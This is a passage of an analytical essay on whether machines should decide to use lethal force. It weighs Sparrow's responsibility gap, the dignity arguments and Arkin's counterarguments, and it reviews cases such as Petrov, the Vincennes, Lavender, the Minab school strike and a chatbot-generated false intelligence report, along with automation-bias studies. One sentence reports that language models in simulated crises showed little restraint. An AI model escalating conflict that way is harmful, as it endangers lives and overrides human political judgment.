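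ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* considers whether the human decision could be even further removed from the strike. The distinction rule applies to the "Parties to the conflict", which normally means states, so perhaps a state could comply just by ordering that its machines attack only military targets. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rule on precautions, which applies to the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The disagreement is over how long before the strike, and in how much detail, those people have to decide.

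### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) quotes an old IBM training manual, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed a similar idea into one of the best-known objections to autonomous weapons.

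In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detected that the soldiers were trying to surrender and killed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it isn't clear whom to try when a machine does it.

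The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong people, or the machine may have learned from experience and made a choice they couldn't have predicted. The commander accepted some risk by sending it out, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. There can therefore be a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for what the machine did. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to take the blame.

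Sparrow's argument also needs the premise that a method of war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow considers this the least we owe an enemy, because without it we treat enemy soldiers like vermin and their families never learn who killed them or why. If that is right, and nobody can justly be held responsible for what a highly autonomous weapon does, using one is wrong. The argument doesn't cover every weapon that can go astray. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, because the officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place.

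The main objection is that commanders and designers already answer for what they deploy. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military law even makes commanders answer for some killings that they neither carried out nor ordered. Under the treaty's test, set out in ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), a superior is liable for a subordinate's breach of the law if the superior both knew about it, or had information that should have made it clear, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them.

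A colonel who reads reports that a drone crew has twice ignored signs of surrender, and sends the same crew out again without acting on them, is liable under command responsibility if the crew kills more surrendering soldiers. The doctrine fits less neatly if the crew is replaced by an autonomous drone with the same record, because a drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But the colonel has still knowingly chosen a weapon that attacks people who are surrendering, and answers directly for that choice. The ordinary rule that people answer for their own attacks is therefore more useful than command responsibility for closing the responsibility gap. Wood relies on that rule, arguing that an autonomous weapon only executes a process that a person started, so any breach must be traceable to that person's choices. The Pentagon's position is similar. An official told CNN that the operator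 and the commanders above them, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

The first failure is harder to deal with. Suppose the drone passed every test and then attacked a surrendering platoon for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI behind it. If it was, nobody is to blame. Wars without robots also produce deaths like this, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends on how often a weapon kills in ways no one could have foreseen. It should shrink after the first known failure, because later commanders can't claim they didn't know the risk.

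An army could also announce that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible for everything it does. Sparrow objects that this would sometimes punish officers for events they couldn't control. That worry is fair, but the policy is less unfair if officers know the terms beforehand and are free to refuse to use the weapon.

Adding a human approval doesn't close the gap by itself. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the software mislabelled it, it is hard to say how much the pilot is to blame. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives a more recent example. A commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander's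 own side neither built nor reviewed the model and can't fully audit it, and published Australian doctrine doesn't say what standard the commander has to meet.

A named person can be blamed for this strike, but that may be the wrong person. If accountability is the reason for having a human decide, the human needs to be able to examine the recommendation and refuse it. The Cove's article ends by reminding officers that they can refuse.

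### Dignity or fewer deaths

The moral argument is that whoever decides to kill a person must be able to understand what it means to end a human life, and that machines can't. They match sensor readings to a target profile. On this view, a machine that selects someone to die denies that person's dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes and the person is a lawful target.

Heyns (2017) calls letting machines decide to kill people "death by algorithm". ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* adds that handing over such decisions also diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapons. Many supporters of this argument think no error rate could be low enough to justify doing so. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) describes the matter as "a moral line" and warns that talk of "acceptable risk" can hide what is at stake. Al-Monitor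 (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in August 2026.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks robots could treat people more humanely than soldiers do. He gives several reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure. It doesn't get frightened or angry, and it needn't cling to a first impression and ignore the evidence against it, as people under stress often do. It may eventually have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before firing. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report any crimes they commit.

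Arkin supports this with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. The share who did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian was 45% among soldiers and 60% among marines.

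These figures are good evidence that human decisions are not always respectful, but weaker evidence that robots would kill fewer civilians. In the survey, "mistreating" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, not killing. Arkin was also comparing real soldiers with robots that did not exist yet. He listed problems still to solve, including how to turn the laws of war into something a machine can use, how to tell combatants from civilians, and how to make clear who is responsible. Machines have become far better at recognising objects since he wrote, around 2010, but that helps mainly with telling combatants from civilians.

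Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, genocidal thinking and the wish to punish a population, and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. That may well be true of revenge, but genocide and collective punishment are often policies that leaders order, and an obedient robot would carry them out without hatred. Soldiers sometimes refuse. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at the enemy. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if even part of the reluctance was real, robots would lack that human restraint.

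Even if Arkin is right about the numbers, he hasn't refuted the dignity argument, which doesn't depend on how many people die. Suppose that taking a town would kill ten civilians if soldiers did it and five if robots did. Arkin's reasoning favours the robots. Anyone who thinks dignity rules them out has to accept five more deaths, and it is hard to see how this respects those five people. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that we already keep rules that may lead to more deaths. Armies may not torture prisoners even when it might save lives, though well over a third of the troops in Arkin's survey thought they should be allowed to.

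I find the comparison with torture only partly convincing.

Someone killed in a robot's attack may suffer nothing that a shell wouldn't have inflicted, whereas a torture victim suffers an obvious further wrong. Heller (2023) challenges arguments that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that a combatant must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice before using lethal force. Much ordinary warfare would fail that standard, since a gun crew firing at a grid reference may never think about the people there. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics suppose, though still strong enough to support a ban.

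It is also hard to say which weapons the dignity argument covers. A system that shoots down missiles kills nobody, so it raises no problem. A weapon that hunts tanks selects vehicles but kills their crews. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow some that target tanks and warships. This distinction makes sense for protecting civilians, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks. But it is a puzzling way to protect dignity, because a machine's choice of target kills the tank's crew just as it would kill an infantryman.

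### Decisions that can start or widen a war

A foreign military aircraft might cross a border during a tense week and switch on its targeting radar. Even if the identification is certain, no civilians are nearby, and both the law and the rules of engagement allow the air defences to fire, a president might still decide not to, because the two governments are due to talk the next day, the pilot may be lost, or the country isn't willing to go to war over one aircraft.

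The political argument starts from cases like this. Whether to risk a war depends on what a country values and how much it is prepared to lose, which no sensor can measure. In a democracy, the public gives leaders the right to make such choices and can remove those who choose badly. A machine has no such mandate, so it shouldn't make choices that could start or widen a war. According to The Cove's article, the legitimacy of every individual strike also comes from the Australian people.

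Leaders also send messages by using force or holding back from it. If the president lets the aircraft go, the other government may conclude that someone chose restraint and show some in return. It learns only how someone configured the machine if it knows that a machine made the decision. A person can also doubt the whole situation, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles false. The language models in Payne's simulated crises showed little sign of such restraint.

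Leaders can keep their authority without making every decision themselves, though. A government can authorise its ships in advance to fire automatically at incoming missiles, and answer to voters for that policy. It may want its rivals to know the response is automatic, because a threat is more believable if no nervous leader can withdraw it. Human leaders have also started plenty of disastrous wars, and many never had to face voters.

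Pre-delegation of this kind works best when the situation is easy to foresee and the response is unlikely to spread. It is riskier when two rivals both rely on it. Suppose each side programs its forces to answer any attack with one that is 20% larger. After an accidental first strike, the tenth reply is about six times the size of that strike (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If both sides program replies that are 20% smaller, the tenth reply is only about a tenth the size of the first strike. If one side escalates by 20% and the other holds back by 20%, the exchange slowly fades, because each pair of replies multiplies the size of the attacks by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. So neither government can tell where its own setting will lead without knowing the other's, which is probably secret. Leaders who authorise each strike themselves can stop after the second one and telephone each other to try to end the exchange, an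 option the two programs don't have.

This argument covers far fewer decisions than the others. Striking the 1,400th target in a campaign a government has already approved will rarely change the course of the war, but officers can't always tell which strike will. After a US strike hit an Iranian elementary school in 2026, some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault. Political leaders can reserve the obvious cases for themselves, such as the first use of force or an attack on a rival's nuclear command posts, but they can't list every strike that might have political consequences.

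### If machines became reliable enough

Suppose engineers built a weapon that harmed fewer civilians than the best-trained soldiers in every kind of fighting.

| Argument | Would it still forbid delegation? |
|---|---|
| Legal | Probably not for individual targets, if users could predict the weapon's effects. A person would still have to decide to use it. |
| Accountability | Only if the weapon's remaining mistakes were of a kind that nobody could foresee. |
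| Moral | Yes, for attacks on people, because the objection was never about mistakes. |
| Political | Yes, for choices about starting or widening a war. Leaders could still authorise limited responses in advance. |

Accuracy and predictability matter separately to the legal and accountability arguments. Suppose weapon A makes a wrongful attack once in 1,000 uses, always because it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers at night. Weapon B makes one once in 10,000 uses, and nobody can ever find out why. A commander who sends A out at night near a hospital has no excuse, because the mistake is foreseeable. If B makes a wrongful attack, its commander can honestly say that no one could have foreseen it. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger against B, even though B kills fewer people by mistake.

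The Red Cross would object to B on legal grounds too, because it regards using a weapon whose effects the user can't understand, predict or explain as equivalent to firing blind. Wood asks only whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, and a well-tested error rate of one in 10,000 might meet that standard. Better test results therefore weaken the legal case for human approval on Wood's view, but they wouldn't satisfy the Red Cross unless people could also explain what the weapon does.

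## What happened when people had to judge a machine's warning or target?

People who want a human to approve each use of force usually expect that person to notice some of the machine's mistakes. Since 1983 several people have had to do this in real situations, with mixed results. In two of these cases the machine wasn't at fault. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely correct data, and Ray Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan had no AI advising it.

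### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Its satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and its computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received these alerts. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he couldn't launch anything himself.

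Petrov, an engineer, knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. His training had also taught him to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, because a smaller one would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. Ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack, but only after any missiles had risen above the horizon, and waiting for that would use up much of their half-hour flight.

Petrov had a few minutes to respond. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. He then waited to find out whether he was right. No missiles came, and investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

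Invented numbers can show why Petrov's reasoning was good. Suppose a real attack would begin with only a handful of missiles one time in 100, while a fault would show a handful half the time. Someone who had thought an attack and a fault equally likely should then favour a fault by 50 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.01). Knowledge of American strategy, which no satellite could detect, can therefore outweigh a high-confidence warning from a sensor. Petrov felt much less sure than that, and later called his decision a 50-50 guess.

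The case shows that a person can correctly reject a high-confidence warning using knowledge from outside the system. It is weaker evidence for the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. If he had passed the warning on, the generals and then the Soviet leader would still have had to believe it. The radars would have found nothing, which might have stopped them or might have come too late. Most of the details also come from interviews Petrov gave after the story became public in the 1990s.

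### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilians and the Iranian military. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked it correctly. The aircraft was climbing along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with an F-14 fighter.

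Rogers had reasons to believe them. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Fourteen months earlier, the crew of another American ship, the USS Stark, had failed to stop an Iraqi jet whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The approaching aircraft also hadn't answered repeated radio warnings, although most went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. But one officer suggested it might be a commercial flight.

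Rogers gave the order to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after Iran Air Flight 655 took off, destroying the plane and killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigators compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded and concluded that the system had worked as designed. They thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw without realising it. The military code may well have come from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment aimed there. The large displays also made the crew's job harder by leaving out altitude. Crew members had to read a changing number on a small readout and work out for themselves whether it was going up.

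A person's approval can therefore add an error to a process that had none. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat, so a correct judgment was possible at the time. This doesn't prove that Aegis should have made the decision alone, because a fighter can transmit a civilian code, and somebody would have had to decide in advance how the system should respond.

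### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April it showed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile.

The Tornado's identification equipment wasn't working, so the aircraft didn't respond to the battery's signal checking whether it was friendly. The battery's crew couldn't easily check with anyone else, and didn't have the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They believed the classification and fired in self-defence.

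The Hornet case was less clear. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, commanders ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" in case they needed them. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is right, the people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire after readying the launchers.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later reviewed the Patriot system's performance and found that it was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That training was reasonable for a barrage of missiles, but it didn't fit a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile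 warnings would have been wrong.

The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a second source of information and had a minute to act on the one they had, so it would be unfair to call them careless. A crew that hesitated at every warning would eventually have hesitated over a real missile.

### Ray Ramos's firefight, 2009

People also make this kind of mistake when no machine has misled them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

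By then the platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. It had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Ramos doesn't say how long he had to decide. He trusted his men and authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

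Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions in close ground combat but never make them. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he doesn't think more data or computing power would let a machine take over, because the task is to judge what people intend, which he says AI does not do. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

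His story supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Human judgment failed on the ridge, even though the troops were experienced and had several sources of information. Those sources may have been less independent than they looked. If the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, the snipers and machine-gunners may have been inclined to see the enemy in any movement, just as two detectors that use the same outdated orbit will raise the same false alarm. His story does show someone accepting responsibility immediately, which no software could have done for him.

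Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. The earlier cases are a reason to be careful even there. Flight 655 was a scheduled flight in a civilian air corridor over water, and the Patriots shot down allied aircraft when almost every aircraft in the sky was friendly.

### Lavender in Gaza, 2023–24

The Israeli magazine *+972* and the outlet Local Call reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the officers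 knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

The Israeli military rejects this account. The Cove presents both versions and treats the approval times, the error rate and the number of targets as disputed.

| Question | *+972*'s sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender exist? | Yes | Yes |
| What is it? | A system that marks people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
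| What did people do? | Often acted as a "rubber stamp" | Analysed the intelligence themselves, with the system's help |
| Are the reported figures right? | About 20 seconds per target and 10% errors | "Baseless in fact" |

If the sources are right, the check could hardly have worked. A ten per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes. According to the report, Lavender sometimes confused militants with police officers, relatives, or people who had the same name or had inherited a militant's phone. Listening for a man's voice would catch the mistake if a woman now had the phone, but not if a policeman or a brother had been mistaken for a militant. The officers would have had information independent of the software but used it only to check the target's sex, which would rarely have revealed a mistake.

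The sources' claims are much harder to verify. Six officers can describe what they saw, but they can't establish how long the average approval took across the army. The military has an interest in denying the claims and hasn't released the records that could settle them. The 10% figure also doesn't show that the software was worse than analysts working without it, since the report includes no comparable error rate for lists that people drew up by hand.

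Peter Layton, whom The Cove cites, argues more broadly from the reports that AI steers its users towards whatever it can count and towards easier targets, and encourages them to act. That may be true, but Lavender is weak evidence for it while the basic facts remain in dispute. The Cove's own conclusion depends less on those facts. It argues that a military that uses AI recommendations on this scale should have a clear procedure for how people approve them, whether officers took 20 seconds or 200.

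### The Minab school, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. At about 10:45 that morning, roughly an hour into the attack, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, and NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* put it at about 165. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

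US records still listed the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late.

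Anyone who had looked for the school could have found it. Reuters found that it had a website and years of public activity online, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an account of American reporting on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites US officials who found that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The New York Times reported that the military's own imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If both dates are right, even the outdated imagery may have shown a school, and its age can't be the whole explanation.

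Reviewers should have had more time than Petrov or Rogers did, because the building couldn't move. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that a site like this would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that the United States had built over decades. Reviewers would normally look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, and nobody has said publicly how long reviewers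 spent on this one.

The people judging the target ultimately approved it. Newser reports that US officials maintain humans still approve every target. Several news organisations have reported that the military's own investigators hold the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), but as of September the government had not publicly admitted responsibility.

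#### What Maven did and didn't do

People initially suspected AI because US forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan strikes, and Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. In March, Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, rejected this and blamed the people who had studied the satellite photographs and kept the target lists. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in selecting the target.

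However, US officials told reporters in September that the investigators had found some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, according to 凤凰网. The staff had expected it to flag outdated or contradictory information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts fit together better than the headlines suggest. People made the original mistake years before the war, and some of their successors then assumed that software would catch it. Albergotti may be right that AI could have found the school, but the AI that Central Command was actually using did not prevent the strike. (Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.)

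Published accounts don't establish whether Maven suggested this building, moved it up the list or merely displayed an existing entry. They also don't show whether the approver could see the date of the imagery. No one can say whether the military would have struck the school without Maven, though a target list that predates the software makes that quite possible.

The official report might resolve some of this. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg learned that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). Until the report is published, the claim that reliance on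 AI contributed to the strike depends on what officials have told journalists.

Even so, Minab is good evidence that human approval can't correct a false record if the person approving consults only that record, though it does little to show that a machine chose to bomb a school.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

During the same war, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cited four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false".

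An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work.

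The officers who read it seem to have known only what was in it. It is unclear how long they had, but they had enough time to get aircraft into the air and armed personnel ready to board. Cargo ships are slow, so they could probably have kept following this one while somebody checked the evidence.

Officials called off the operation just before it began, after they looked further into the report and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN's account doesn't explain what made them look. This matters because if a routine check before every boarding caught the error, the system worked, though alarmingly late, but if one officer happened to feel uneasy, the next false report may get through. The ship's actual cargo and destination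 also remain unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That plausibly describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well, since they apparently didn't know a machine had been involved and trusted a colleague's report, as officers did long before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", but she thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

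The same anonymous source said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been dangerous, but nobody can know how China would have responded. The firmer conclusion is that an error can reach the person who decides without any sign that it came from a chatbot. An officer who would have questioned a chatbot's answer had no particular reason to doubt the same claim in a normal-looking report.

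### Who knew something the machine didn't?

In both cases where people stopped a mistake, they used information from outside the machine's output. In most of the other cases, such information existed but didn't reach the person who needed it.

| Case | Source of the error | Independent information | Did it reach the person deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Satellite warning | Expectations about a real attack; doubts about the system | Yes |
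| Vincennes | Crew's reading of the data | Another ship's assessment | No |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Software's classification | The wider air picture | No |
| Ramos | Human reports | None that Ramos mentions | No |
| Lavender | Software, if the sources are right | A brief check of the target's sex, by the same account | Yes, but it missed most kinds of error |
| Minab | Outdated target record | The 2019 note; the school's website | Apparently not |
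| Chinese ship | Chatbot's answer | The intelligence behind the report | Yes, just before the boarding |

People caught the error in both cases, so the simple contrast between Petrov and the Chinese ship is a little misleading. Keating treats Petrov as the person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop, and the ship as a warning about the limits of that idea. The difference is that Petrov knew he was judging a machine and already had reasons to doubt it, while the officers dealing with the ship had to look for theirs.

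Independent knowledge can also mislead operators. Petrov and Rogers both relied on what they expected an enemy to do. Petrov doubted a correct-looking warning because he expected a real American attack to be huge, while Rogers believed a false one because he expected an Iranian attack that weekend. We admire the first expectation and criticise the second largely because we know the outcomes. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles, Petrov's reasoning would have been just as sensible, but it would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

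Famous successes like Petrov's are limited evidence of good judgment, partly because an officer who dismissed every warning would have done the same thing that night, and would also have dismissed a real attack. To tell good judgment from a habit of dismissing warnings, we would need to see how the same person handled true warnings as well as false ones. Both kinds of error have killed people. The crew of the Stark failed to fire at an aircraft that was attacking, and the crew of the Vincennes fired at one that wasn't.

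The cases are also a selected sample. Petrov became famous because he was right and because the alternative was nuclear war. Investigators studied the Vincennes and the Patriots because people died, and journalists could examine Minab partly because the school had left so many traces. An officer who removes a bad target from a list rarely makes the news, and neither does a mistaken strike in a place that no reporter can reach. We therefore can't infer from two successes in seven cases how often human approval works. Laboratory experiments can measure that more directly, because the researchers know which of the machine's recommendations are wrong. To measure it in real operations, a military would have to record every recommendation its software made, including the ones people refused, and then find out which were right.

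## Does human approval catch machine errors, and what makes it better?

In a typical laboratory test of human approval, participants do a task, receive advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and decide whether to take it. Few of these experiments use military tasks, and even fewer use soldiers, so some of the most useful evidence comes from doctors and other civilian experts.

### Two ways to rely too much on a machine

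Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on bad advice, as when a commander approves a strike on a crane truck because software labeled it a launcher. In an error of omission, people miss something because the software didn't flag it, such as a real launcher in the corner of the screen with no box around it. People can also make the opposite error and reject advice they should have trusted, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

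The usual explanation for automation bias is limited attention. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they already have a lot to think about. Checking takes effort, and people have a reason to put that effort into other tasks when an aid has been consistently right.

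Time pressure makes both errors more likely. A commander with 90 seconds can read a recommendation but may not have time to open the images it is based on, and searching the rest of the screen for things the software missed would take even longer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who called the time operators get to review intelligence "exceedingly small".

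People get worse at spotting problems during long monitoring, even when they have plenty of time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them after about half an hour. Rare problems are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

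Improving software can make its users worse at catching the mistakes that remain. An operator who reviews 50 recommendations a shift, from software that is wrong once in 200 times, will see one mistake every four shifts on average. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

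### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

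In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

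These differences are modest, and they count switches to right and wrong answers alike, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes. Some switches either fixed an error or created one. Among people who did badly in practice, only about half of these switches fixed an error when the person knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% when the person knew a lot. Knowing about AI seems to help people choose which advice to take, though people who learn about AI may also differ in other ways.

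Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined tighter time limits with better-hidden aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. The extra switching may also have been sensible, because someone who can't see the aircraft's tail has more reason to listen to advice. Many participants had good reason to listen in every round, since they averaged 53% correct in the practice rounds and guessing would have got them 50%.

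Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2%.

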